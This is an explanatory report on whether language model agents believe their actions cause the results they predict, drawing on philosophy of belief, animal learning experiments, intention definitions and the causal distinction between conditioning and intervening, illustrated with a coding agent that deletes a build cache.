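# Do language model agents believe that their actions cause the results they predict?

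## How language model agents act and predict results

A language model agent is a large language model together with software that runs some of the model's output as commands. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) based on the text so far. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. On its own, this process produces only text, but engineers can connect the model to a terminal, a browser or a database, where some of the text works as commands that change files or send messages. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines such agents as language models that reason, act and interact, and lists medical diagnosis, logistics and financial market analysis among their uses.

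Language model agents can often state what a command will do before it runs. When an agent predicts a result and then produces it, we may be right to infer that it believed its prediction and knew what it was doing, but that inference needs several intermediate steps.

Suppose a user complains that a project's builds keep picking up old files. A coding agent writes that the next build will be slower because the build tool will have to recompile everything, then deletes the tool's cache file. It runs the build and reads in the log that it took ninety seconds, whereas earlier builds took twenty. The agent's prediction was correct, but did the agent believe that deleting the file would slow the build down?

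### One cycle of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps followed by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which works in a fairly typical way. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the permissions that apply, the current folder and the user's request. The model's context is all the text it has as input at a given moment. In the cache example, the context initially contains the complaint about old files and the description of a tool for running shell commands.

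The model then writes, usually starting with reasoning text, for instance that the old files may come from the cache and that clearing it would be an easy test. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the now common practice of having a model alternate such text with actions. It defines a piece of reasoning text as a thought, which changes nothing in the environment, brings back no observation, and only adds to the context from which the model continues writing. "The next build will be slower" is a thought in this sense, so it can influence the agent's later actions only by being in the context.

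After reasoning, the model writes a tool call, which here is a structured request that names the shell tool and gives it a line such as `rm build.cache`. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". Other software executes the command and sends back the result. When a developer supplies the tool, the model receives a description of the inputs and whatever the tool returned, but not the tool's code. For common jobs such as running shell commands, Anthropic publishes standard tool descriptions and has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs that use them. So a model may issue the right command simply because commands of that form worked in its training data.

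The agent can still be a cause even though it relies on other software to carry out its actions. A person who deletes a file also relies on an operating system to do it. But during the job, the model's only evidence about its own effects is the information returned to it.

An observation is the text or image that the environment returns after a tool call. A successful deletion normally returns nothing. The harness appends this empty result to the context and queries the model again. Codex makes every request self-contained, so each one includes the whole history, and each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the earlier conversation. An agent that deleted a cache file forty steps ago can use that fact only if the history or its replacement still includes it.

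In the next cycle, the model requests a build, the harness runs it, and the model receives the log. If the log contradicts the forecast, the model can address the discrepancy in its next thought and change the plan. *SemaClaw* (2026) treats this as the way the loop corrects itself. The model does not always correct its mistakes, however. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a model running without reasoning text kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one, even though the evidence was in its context. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool.

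A model can compute its token probabilities deterministically while the program running it samples from them at random. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a difference of a few tokens can grow into a different plan, tool call and outcome. From the same context, the agent might delete the cache in one run and open a configuration file in another. A single run is therefore weak evidence of any stable disposition, which matters when judging what an agent believes.

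### Three things that researchers call prediction

Research on agents uses "prediction" to mean the probability a model gives to the text of an observation, a forecast the model writes before acting, or an internal state that carries information about the result. Each needs its own test, because success at one does not guarantee success at another.

A language model gives probabilities even to text it will never write. An experimenter can therefore let the harness run the build, feed the real log to the model one token at a time, and record the probability the model gave each token just before it arrived. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write this quantity as p(o_t | h_t, a_t), the probability of observation o at step t given the history h and the action a. The probability of a whole log is the product of its token probabilities, so researchers usually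 add logarithms instead. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its surprisal. If the log contains the words "cache miss" and the model gives "miss" a probability of 0.8, the surprisal is about 0.3 bits; at 0.05 it is about 4.3 bits. A model for which "miss" has low surprisal after the cache file is deleted, and high surprisal while the file is still there, has learned something about how deletions relate to logs.

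It is harder to tell exactly what the model has learned. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" has lower surprisal than "Tokyo". The model may have learned which city is the capital, or only that "Paris" ends such sentences more often in its training data. The paper leaves both explanations open, and the same doubt applies to predicting "cache miss" after a deletion.

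There are also practical reasons to handle these probabilities with care. A deployed agent never writes observations, since the harness supplies them, and the usual fine-tuning on recorded agent runs leaves them out of the loss (the error score that training reduces). In the terminal recordings that Zhang and colleagues used, observations made up about 45% of the tokens, so the usual method trains the model to imitate a little over half of each recording and gives it the rest only as context. Observations also contain boilerplate. Every terminal observation in the data opened with the same header, which is easy to predict whatever the command was, so the researchers scored tokens separately by position and by type of content. In a build log, perhaps only the duration and the line about the cache depend on the deletion.

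A written forecast is easier to recognise. It is a statement such as "the next build will be slower", written before the result is known. Some systems require one at every step. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) prompts a model for a few sentences about the next observation and passes them to the acting agent. In its worked example, the agent is trying to get water from a sink that is still off, and the forecast is that the cup will come back empty. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) forecasts several steps ahead. It uses one prompt to request a numbered list of likely observations and another to tell the agent that it "first imagines and then acts".

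In both designs, the forecast and the choice come from separate prompts, so the acting agent may not have produced the correct forecast in its context. A forecast also need not affect the agent's choice. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) made simulation an optional tool, and many agents tended not to call it even where it improved their foresight.

A language world model is a language model used to predict the next observation from the history so far and a given action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) contrasts it with a policy, which chooses an action based on the situation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's action is to run a Python script. The world model writes out the full error report, including the out-of-memory failure, by reasoning about array sizes without running the script.

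Deletions are difficult for a language world model because their effects may not appear until later. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* that deleting a file called report.txt may return nothing informative, yet a later attempt to read that file should return an error. Their simulator keeps an explicit record of what is currently true, separate from the transcript, so that the change persists. Similarly, deleting the cache file prints nothing but makes a later build slow. A model could correctly predict the empty line after a deletion without understanding what the deletion did.

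"World model" in this usage refers to a role, and the same network can also serve as the agent. The Qwen Team uses its models both as stand-alone simulators and as a starting point for training agents. When the network works as a simulator, it receives the action as part of its input, and the action may be anyone's. Predicting what happens when someone deletes a cache file differs from predicting what happens because of one's own deletion, even if the two predictions are worded identically.

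The remaining sense concerns the model's computation between reading and writing text. To compute its next token, a model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which may carry information that appears nowhere in the text. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) takes the activations at the last token of a tool call and, without changing the model, fits a logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, to tell correct calls from incorrect ones. In the cache example, researchers could collect many tool calls, label each by whether the next build slowed down, and train the probe on activations from before the build ran. If the probe then did well on new calls, that would show that the activations carried information about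 the slowdown.

Such a probe might succeed only because activations also carry information about the agent's next action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes on one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, identified the next action correctly 66.49% of the time after the model had reasoned and 41.5% before, compared with 25% for guessing. Since deleting a cache usually goes with a slow build, a probe that detected only the deletion would look like one that detected an expected slowdown. To rule this out, the experimenter has to compare cases where the command is the same but the result differs, for example because one project has its cache switched off.

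Even if an agent's internal states carry information about the result, that information may not affect what the agent does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) distinguishes internal states that carry information about the world from states that are causally effective in producing behaviour. A probe can establish only that a state carries information. Researchers test for causal effect with an activation intervention, changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) applies this test to decisions to call a tool by locating the signal for the decision, suppressing or injecting it, and examining how the subsequent reasoning changes. In the cache file example, an experimenter would shift the state associated with "slow build" towards "fast build" and check whether the agent still allowed extra time for the build.

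### Prediction, belief and desire

Even if the real log has low surprisal, the written forecast is right, and an internal state carries the information and affects behaviour, the agent may not believe that the deletion causes the slow build. That would be an instrumental belief, a belief that a certain action of one's own brings about a certain outcome, and accurate prediction may not require one. People tend to clear caches in projects that are already in trouble, and those projects may build slowly anyway. A model that had learned only this association could forecast the slow build just as well.

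The answer to this report's question bears on whether machines can want things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is action-based. In its simple form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This definition is too broad, because a woman who tends to stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter but does not want to. Philosophers therefore often prefer a version that relies on belief, in which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about.

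On the belief version, if the coding agent wants a build free of old files, it deletes the cache because it believes that this will help, and it would try something else if it came to believe that the old files had another source. An agent without beliefs about the effects of its own actions can't have a desire of this kind, because the disposition depends on those beliefs. An agent that cleared caches only because its training examples showed caches being cleared at this point would be closer to the woman who stutters.

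An observer has to judge an agent's beliefs and desires together, from its whole pattern of behaviour, because each is defined in terms of the other. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the definitions from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true.

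Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that some language agents have beliefs. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are agents that keep a written memory and use it to plan each day. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. In such agents, the best candidate for a belief is a sentence in the memory, provided the agent also has the right dispositions. By that standard, the sentence "deleting the cache will slow the next build" in a coding agent's memory could count as a belief if the agent also acts accordingly. The party is good evidence of organised behaviour but weaker evidence of an instrumental belief, because nobody checked whether the agent would have stopped inviting people if invitations had made no difference to who came.

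Behaviour that does not fit an agent's forecast is also hard to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) splits an agent's decision into a belief about the current state, a preference over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns both into an action. In its experiments on a text-based grid world, the model could behave suboptimally even while task-relevant information remained available inside it. Suppose an agent writes that a build will be slow, then sets a time limit that only a fast build could meet. The agent might have had no relevant belief, it might have had no preference for finishing the build, or it might have had the belief but not used it when setting the limit.

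The belief version of the theory also has critics. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault and, out of nerves, serves that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, but she doesn't want to fault. This objection is relevant to agents whose every written forecast becomes input to the next step. Other theories of desire don't require beliefs about effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, and another in which it means using representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning, which a creature unable to move could still do. Someone who holds either view can deny that the coding agent has any instrumental beliefs and still leave open whether it wants something.

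## What it takes to believe that one's action causes an effect

The coding agent wrote that the next build would be slower, then deleted the cache file, and the build was slower. Whether the agent believed that deleting the file would slow the build depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. On the behavioural view, a system believes whatever best makes sense of its behaviour. On the representational view, it also needs an internal state that represents the fact and helps to produce the action. On the conceptual view, it needs concepts, such as the concept of a cause or of itself. The same agent could therefore count as having the belief on one view but not on another.

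### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

We ascribe beliefs to people without looking inside their heads. If a colleague starts a large build just before lunch and warns us that it will take longer than usual, we take her to believe that it will be slow. Interpretationists such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett think there is nothing further to find out about whether she believes it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires when its behaviour is complex enough and beliefs and desires explain that behaviour best. The view ascribes beliefs and desires together, much as Stalnaker defines them as a pair. Dispositionalists hold the very similar view that to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true.

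On the behavioural view, believing that an action causes an effect is nothing more than having a prediction of the effect that reliably guides choice. The coding agent believes that deleting the cache slows the next build if it allows more time for the build after a deletion, and if it postpones the deletion when the user has a demonstration in five minutes. Someone who objects that this is only prediction has to say what else belief requires, and why we never require it of people.

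Goldstein and Levinstein find the behavioural evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents can break a large task into parts, debug code across several files and try again when a plan fails, and it is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. The fact that a model only produces text doesn't count against this description, since a person whose whole life consisted of text could still have beliefs. But the agent's goals come from a user's prompt, each session starts without memory of the last, and a slight rewording can change what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious objection, because it makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal in different ways.

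They consider two replies. The first is that each session may be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. That would be enough for the cache agent, whose belief only has to last for one job. We would then check whether it keeps allowing for a slow build when someone rewords the complaint or renames the file. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs. In that case, the model's statements can differ from its beliefs, so a written forecast is a poor guide to what the agent believes, and its choices are a better one.

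### Belief as an internal representation

Behaviour can look sensible when nothing like a belief produces it. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen give the example of ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The ants act as if they know their nestmates are dead, but the smell of oleic acid triggers the same response every time. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. On this view, the ant's state may represent something, but it isn't a belief because it doesn't play that part.

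Starzak and Newen follow the philosopher Kim Sterelny on the role a state must play to count as a belief. A belief is decoupled from any particular action, because what the animal does depends on how the belief combines with its other beliefs and its desires. Someone who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan, or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. But once we know that an ant has registered oleic acid, we can predict almost exactly what it will do next. An animal can learn and still have states that are tied to particular actions. The piping plover, which fakes a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, can learn that certain people are harmless, but when it takes an approaching creature for a predator, the display is its only response. Starzak and Newen think that decoupling comes in degrees, so a state can be more or less like a belief.

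Suppose an internal state of the coding agent carries the information that deleting the cache slows the build. This state is a good candidate for a belief if it leads the agent to raise a time limit in one project, postpone the deletion in another, and delete the cache deliberately for a user who wants to time a full rebuild. If it only ever leads the agent to add a stock warning after each deletion, it is more like the plover's state.

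Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations. They consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for an internal state to count as a representation. It should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and come from some process of selection. They think training counts as such a process. Their main case is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. The researchers could use probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations for a square, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

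So a model trained only on text can keep track of what moves do to a board, although other researchers have found that Othello-GPT relies partly on a large collection of one-off rules. This still falls short of an instrumental belief. The lists contain both players' moves, and the model predicts which moves are legal rather than choosing moves in order to win. The experiment never required it to treat any move as its own. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise separate representation from action, concluding that language models have robust internal representations but leaving open whether they have robust dispositions to act. They expect representationalists to have an easier time than interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals.

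An agent may also need some coherence among its goals. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (April 2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argued that behavioural accounts of agency already include this condition, since an observer can infer goals only from coherent behaviour. He thinks a representational account has to add it, because each of a system's internal representations may have a clear content while the system as a whole keeps undoing its own work. Shea gives the example of a buffet, where he wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends to think well of him. If he weighed these goals differently from one moment to the next, he would achieve neither, however well he calculated each step. He adds that people are often incoherent too, and that the risk of incoherence grows as a system's ways of pursuing goals become more complex.

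A coding agent might delete the cache to get rid of old files and then, two steps later, restore it from a backup to speed up the build. Each step could rest on a correct belief about its effect, so coherence doesn't seem necessary for a single instrumental belief. It matters more for whether there is one agent to hold the belief and whether anyone could detect it. An observer who can't tell which goal a choice served can't infer the belief behind it.

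### Belief that requires concepts

Donald Davidson was also an interpretationist, but he thought belief required much more than Dennett did. According to Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, Davidson held that a creature needs the concept of belief to have any beliefs, and that it can have this concept only if it can interpret language. Part of his argument, as Starzak and Newen reconstruct it, is that the content of a belief depends on its place among many other beliefs. A dog that barks up a tree seems to believe that a squirrel is there, but on this view it can have a belief about squirrels only if it has many other beliefs about them, most of them true, such as that they are small furry animals that hide nuts.

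This argument is strongest for beliefs about causing. Someone who believes that deleting the file causes a slow build should also expect that the build would have been faster without the deletion, that the deletion has the same effect whoever performs it, and that slowing the build in some other way won't delete the file. If a system has none of these expectations, it is doubtful that its belief is about causation rather than correlation. Similarly, if a system never distinguishes its own deletions from a colleague's, it is doubtful that it has beliefs about its own deletions rather than about deletions in general.

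Another demanding idea is that an agent should be aware of its reasons as reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes people who see the last bus about to leave and start running. They may not know whether they are running to reach the bus in time or to make the driver notice them and wait. He calls such actions information-based but unreflective, and distinguishes them from actions that people perform partly because they see a reason for them. Both kinds are purposive. If he is right, the coding agent could use the information that deletions slow builds without treating it as a reason. If it writes "I am raising the time limit because the cache is gone", we still need to find out whether the missing cache affected its choice.

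The conceptual view rules out many candidates, including every animal without language. Stephen Stich makes a milder argument that animals may have beliefs, but we could never say what those beliefs are because we share too little background with them. Allen objects to settling such questions by definition. If chemists had defined gold by its colour and hardness before comparing samples, they would have prejudged what gold was. He thinks researchers should likewise let comparisons between animals, people and machines shape the concept of a mental state.

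Language models write fluently about causes, beliefs and themselves, but they could have learned all of it from what people wrote about these things. A model can therefore pass a verbal test of concepts far more easily than a rat can, but passing is weaker evidence that it has the concepts. Tests designed for animals that can't talk may be more useful.

### How psychologists test animals for belief and desire

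In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for judging whether an animal's beliefs and desires explain its action. The action shows an instrumental belief only if it changes when the contingency between action and outcome changes, and it shows a desire only if it changes when the outcome loses its value. They defended these criteria against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995).

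Contingency is the probability of an outcome given an action, minus its probability without the action:

contingency = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose we divide a rat's session at a lever into ten-second periods. A food pellet arrives in 40 of the 100 periods in which the rat presses and in 10 of the 100 in which it doesn't, so the contingency, which is the difference between these two rates, is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The experimenter then adds free pellets until food also arrives in 40 of every 100 periods without a press. The contingency falls to zero, although food follows a press as often as before. A rat that presses because it believes that pressing brings food should now press less, whereas one that has only learned that food tends to follow pressing has no reason to change. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* reports that Dickinson later used this idea to define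 instrumental actions as those controlled by the contingency between action and outcome.

Contingencies in records of other people's behaviour can be misleading. Suppose 100 builds come from troubled projects, where 90% of builds are slow whatever anyone does, and 100 come from healthy projects, where 10% are slow. Developers deleted the cache before 80 of the troubled builds and 20 of the healthy ones. Of the 100 builds that followed a deletion, 72 + 2 = 74 were slow, compared with 18 + 8 = 26 of the other 100. The contingency is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, even though the deletions had no effect. In the rat's case, the experimenter controls when food arrives, so no hidden cause can produce both the pressing and the pellets.

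An omission schedule makes the contingency negative, so the animal gets food only if it refrains from a certain action. Heyes and Dickinson show the record of one pigeon over 40 trials. The bird had learned that a small visual stimulus reliably signalled food, and pecked at it whenever it appeared. From then on, every peck cancelled the food for that trial. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing, so the stimulus stopped being a signal for food and the pecking died out. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the stimulus again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice, and according to Heyes and Dickinson it often continues indefinitely.

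Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that animals on such a schedule may still believe that their action works, because they sometimes succeed. They cited an experiment by Hershberger in which chicks kept approaching a food bowl and succeeded about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson answered that this doesn't fit the order of events. If the pigeon believed that pecking produced food, then food after a peck should strengthen the belief. Yet the pecking, which prevented food from coming, returned after trials in which the bird had held off and been fed. One bird is only an illustration, but the cyclic pattern is hard to reconcile with a belief that pecking brings food.

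The pigeon is probably the nearest animal counterpart to the problem with language model agents. It had learned what the stimulus predicted, and it adjusted when the prediction stopped holding. Its expectation of food also drove its behavior, but it didn't peck in order to bring about an effect. We could put a coding agent in the same position by making cache deletion restore old files from a backup, while leaving the cache alone lets a nightly job clean them up. An agent with an instrumental belief should learn to leave the cache alone, and a clean build shouldn't make it start deleting the cache again.

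Experimenters test for desire by changing the value of the outcome. In Butterfill's simplified description of an experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters make the rat ill, which gives it an aversion to the sugar, and then keep it away from sugar until it recovers. When the rat returns to the lever, it at first presses as vigorously as a rat that likes sugar. When sugar arrives, the rat avoids it and soon stops pressing. Butterfill concludes that the rat had been pressing to get the sugar, which it still wanted because it had not yet found out that it now disliked it.

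This simplified experiment doesn't show why the rat stopped pressing, since it had just received something nasty for pressing and might have stopped for that reason alone. An experimenter can avoid this by letting the rat taste the sugar away from the lever, then testing it with a lever that delivers nothing. Butterfill notes that the real experiments had controls that he leaves out.

A negative result can also mislead. Dickinson and Dawson found that switching rats from hunger to thirst changed their instrumental behaviour only if they had already consumed sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson point out that one would expect the switch to change how much a rat wants sugar solution. An experimenter who didn't know that the rats needed this earlier experience would wrongly have concluded that their behaviour had nothing to do with belief and desire. Similarly,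 suppose we tell a coding agent halfway through a job that the old files no longer matter, and it deletes the cache anyway. It may never have been deleting the cache because of the old files, or it may not have connected what we told it with what it was doing.

Allen and Bekoff objected more generally that nobody can test a hypothesis about an animal's mind in isolation, since one can always save it by changing some background assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and said they had never claimed to offer a decisive test. But they thought the greater danger was attributing beliefs and desires too readily. People naturally explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by what it wants, so a theory of real beliefs and desires has to say when such explanations fail.

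Allen and Bekoff also argued that a mental state might have content without producing rational action, and gave as examples a predator's search image and a bee's cognitive map. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell that such a state had content. Evolution has fitted animals to their surroundings, so even an unthinking response looks reasonable in normal conditions. It can be distinguished from a rational action only when actions have unusual consequences.

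For a language model, training takes the place of evolution. Training alone can produce sensible commands, so sensible commands in an ordinary project are weak evidence that the model has beliefs about their effects. A model's weights also normally stay fixed while it is in use, which matters because the philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state that can't change in response to evidence isn't a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence in their context, which changes their activations but not their weights. A contingency test therefore has to include evidence in the context that the contingency has changed, and its result applies only to that session.

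### Definitions of agency and intention

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The belief criterion for animals similarly tests whether behaviour changes when an action's effects change. For a language model, however, it matters when the adaptation happens. Suppose that engineers trained the model again from scratch in a world where deleting caches made builds faster, and that the new model deleted caches more often. The model and its training process together would have adapted. But if someone tampered with the build tool during a job so that deleting caches had a different effect, the finished model might go on deleting them as before. A belief that guides a particular deletion has to be in the finished model, so a test for that belief should change the action's effects during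 the job.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some alternative action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows that he will.

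The slow build is like Alice's car. Suppose that getting rid of the old files is worth 10 to the coding agent and a slow build is worth −3. Deleting the cache is worth 7, and leaving it is worth 0. If leaving the cache were guaranteed to get rid of the old files too, leaving it would be worth 10, which is at least as good as 7, so the agent intends to get rid of them. If leaving the cache were instead guaranteed to make the build slow, leaving it would be worth −3, which is less than 7, so the agent doesn't intend the slow build. It may still believe that deleting the cache will cause one. A test of intentions would miss this belief. To detect it, the experimenter has to make the speed of the build matter, for instance by setting a deadline.

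Ward and colleagues refine the definition for harder cases. Someone may give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, when none of these reasons alone would have been enough. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good. They also make intentions depend on circumstances. For example, a spy may send signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to head for the mines anyway, the spy didn't intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever the spy did.

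What an agent intends depends on its beliefs about what causes what. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but not intentionally, because he thought the pedestrian was someone else. Similarly, a coding agent that empties a folder without knowing that the cache is inside will slow the build without having believed that emptying the folder would do so.

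Ward and colleagues represent such a picture as a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities, with arrows for causal influence. An agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to its utility. The animal experiments test much the same two links, the first by changing the contingency between action and outcome and the second by devaluing the outcome. Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural definition of intention, and prove that it agrees with their graph-based one if the agent is robustly optimal and only adapts its behaviour to gain utility. Language model agents are not that reliable, and one that keeps reaching for a pepper shaker that isn't there can fail to adapt for many reasons. Failure to adapt is therefore weaker evidence that an agent lacks a belief than successful adaptation is that it has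 one.

### Four requirements for an instrumental belief

These tests and definitions suggest four things to look for in the coding agent. The first is that its prediction varies with its action. In the same project, it should predict a slow build if it deletes the cache and a normal one if it doesn't. An agent that predicts a slow build either way, perhaps because the user has complained so much, may well be right, but its prediction doesn't depend on the deletion. All three views of belief require this variation, because a prediction that is the same for every option can't favour one option over another.

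The prediction also has to track the difference that the action makes. An agent that had learned from the 200 builds above would expect a slow build 74% of the time after a deletion and 26% of the time otherwise, so its predictions would vary with the action even though the action had no effect. To meet this requirement, the agent should predict no extra delay in a project where the build tool ignores the cache, but some delay in a healthy project where the tool depends on it. The representational and conceptual views both require this for a belief about causing. The behavioural view does not require it if we ask only whether the agent expects slow builds after deletions. But an interpretationist needs it to say that the agent believes its deletion *causes* the delay, since otherwise the agent's choices fit the weaker belief that slow builds follow deletions equally well.

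The prediction must also guide the choice. An agent that predicts a slow build should raise its time limit, or delete the cache at a better time. The behavioural view requires only that predictions and choices fit together reliably across many situations. The representational view requires that the internal state carrying the prediction help cause the choice, which researchers can test by intervening on the model's activations. Proponents of the conceptual view may also require that the agent treat the expected delay as a reason to raise the limit.

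Finally, the agent has to represent the effect as its own. A rat in a box meets this requirement almost by default, because nobody else is pressing the lever. A language model's context may contain deletions by the user, by another agent and by the model itself, all in the same kind of text. Suppose a colleague's script clears a second cache while the agent is working. The agent should attribute to itself only the part of the delay that came from its own deletion, whether "itself" means the model, the session or the whole program. On the behavioural view, the agent only has to show this in what it does, for instance by restoring the file it deleted and leaving the colleague's cache alone. On the representational view, something inside the model has to mark the deletion as the agent's own, though the mark could be as simple as a link between the option it is considering and the expected result.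 On the conceptual view, the agent must also be able to think of the deletion as something it did and could have refrained from doing.

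## What can be proved about prediction and causal knowledge

A model that learned from the records of the 200 builds would be wrong about what deletions do, and more records of the same kind wouldn't correct it, because its predictions already match such records. Some mathematical results formalize this problem. But others show that an agent that does well enough on enough tasks must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the agent can see, what it learned from and how well it performs.

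### Conditioning and intervening

If we see a colleague restart a server, we can infer that the server had probably hung, but if we restart it ourselves by pressing the wrong key, we learn nothing about whether it had hung. With the colleague, we condition on the restart, which means we treat it as evidence about the situation in which it occurred. We should treat our own slip as an intervention, an action set from outside the situation, and update our beliefs only about its effects. The usual notation for the probability of an outcome o is P(o | a) when we condition on an action a, and P(o | do(a)) when we intervene.

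*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show what goes wrong when a model conditions on actions that it chose itself. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, learns from recordings that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

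This model predicts perfectly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, it infers that the prize is there and predicts a prize with certainty, and this prediction is always correct.

Now suppose the model has to play. It still gives each box a probability of one half, so the program running it picks one at random, say box 1. If the model treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it applies Bayes' rule as before:

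P(prize in 1 | open 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 2. The model is therefore certain of a prize whichever box it opens, yet it wins only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's choice as one made without knowing where the prize is. Such a choice has the same probability in both cases, so that probability cancels out of Bayes' rule, which leaves P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = ½.

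The model can't work out from the recordings alone that it should do this. In a different game, a host could wait until the player has chosen and then put the prize in that box. The recordings would look the same, but the player's choice would determine where the prize is, so certainty would be justified. To predict the results of its own choices, the model needs to know what causes what and which items in the sequence it produced itself. Ortega and colleagues compare the second requirement with the human brain, which sends its sensory system a copy of each motor command so that it doesn't mistake the body's own movements for outside events.

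An agent that writes its thoughts into its own context runs a similar risk. It may write down a guess that the old files come from the cache, and a few steps later treat what it wrote as evidence.

### A worked example: deploying software

In an invented example with less extreme numbers, a company's engineers can see whether a new build of their software is sound, and 60% of builds are. They deploy 95% of the sound builds and 5% of the unsound ones. Deployment succeeds 98% of the time when the build is sound and 10% of the time when it isn't. The logs record whether the engineers deployed each build and whether the deployment succeeded, but not whether the build was sound.

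Out of 10,000 builds, 6,000 are sound and 4,000 are not. The engineers deploy 5,700 of the sound builds and 200 of the unsound ones, 5,900 in all. Of these, 5,606 succeed: 5,586 sound builds and 20 unsound ones. A model that has learned the logs perfectly therefore assigns a probability of 5,606 / 5,900, or about 95%, to success after "deploy".

An agent built on this model then takes over and deploys every build without looking. It deploys all 6,000 sound builds, of which 5,880 succeed, and all 4,000 unsound ones, of which 400 succeed. Its success rate is 6,280 / 10,000, or 63%. In symbols:

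P(success | deploy) = (0.60 × 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

P(success | do(deploy)) = 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.10 ≈ 0.63

Deployment works the same way in both calculations. The calculations differ only in the share of deployed builds that are sound, which is 97% when the engineers choose and 60% when the agent deploys everything.

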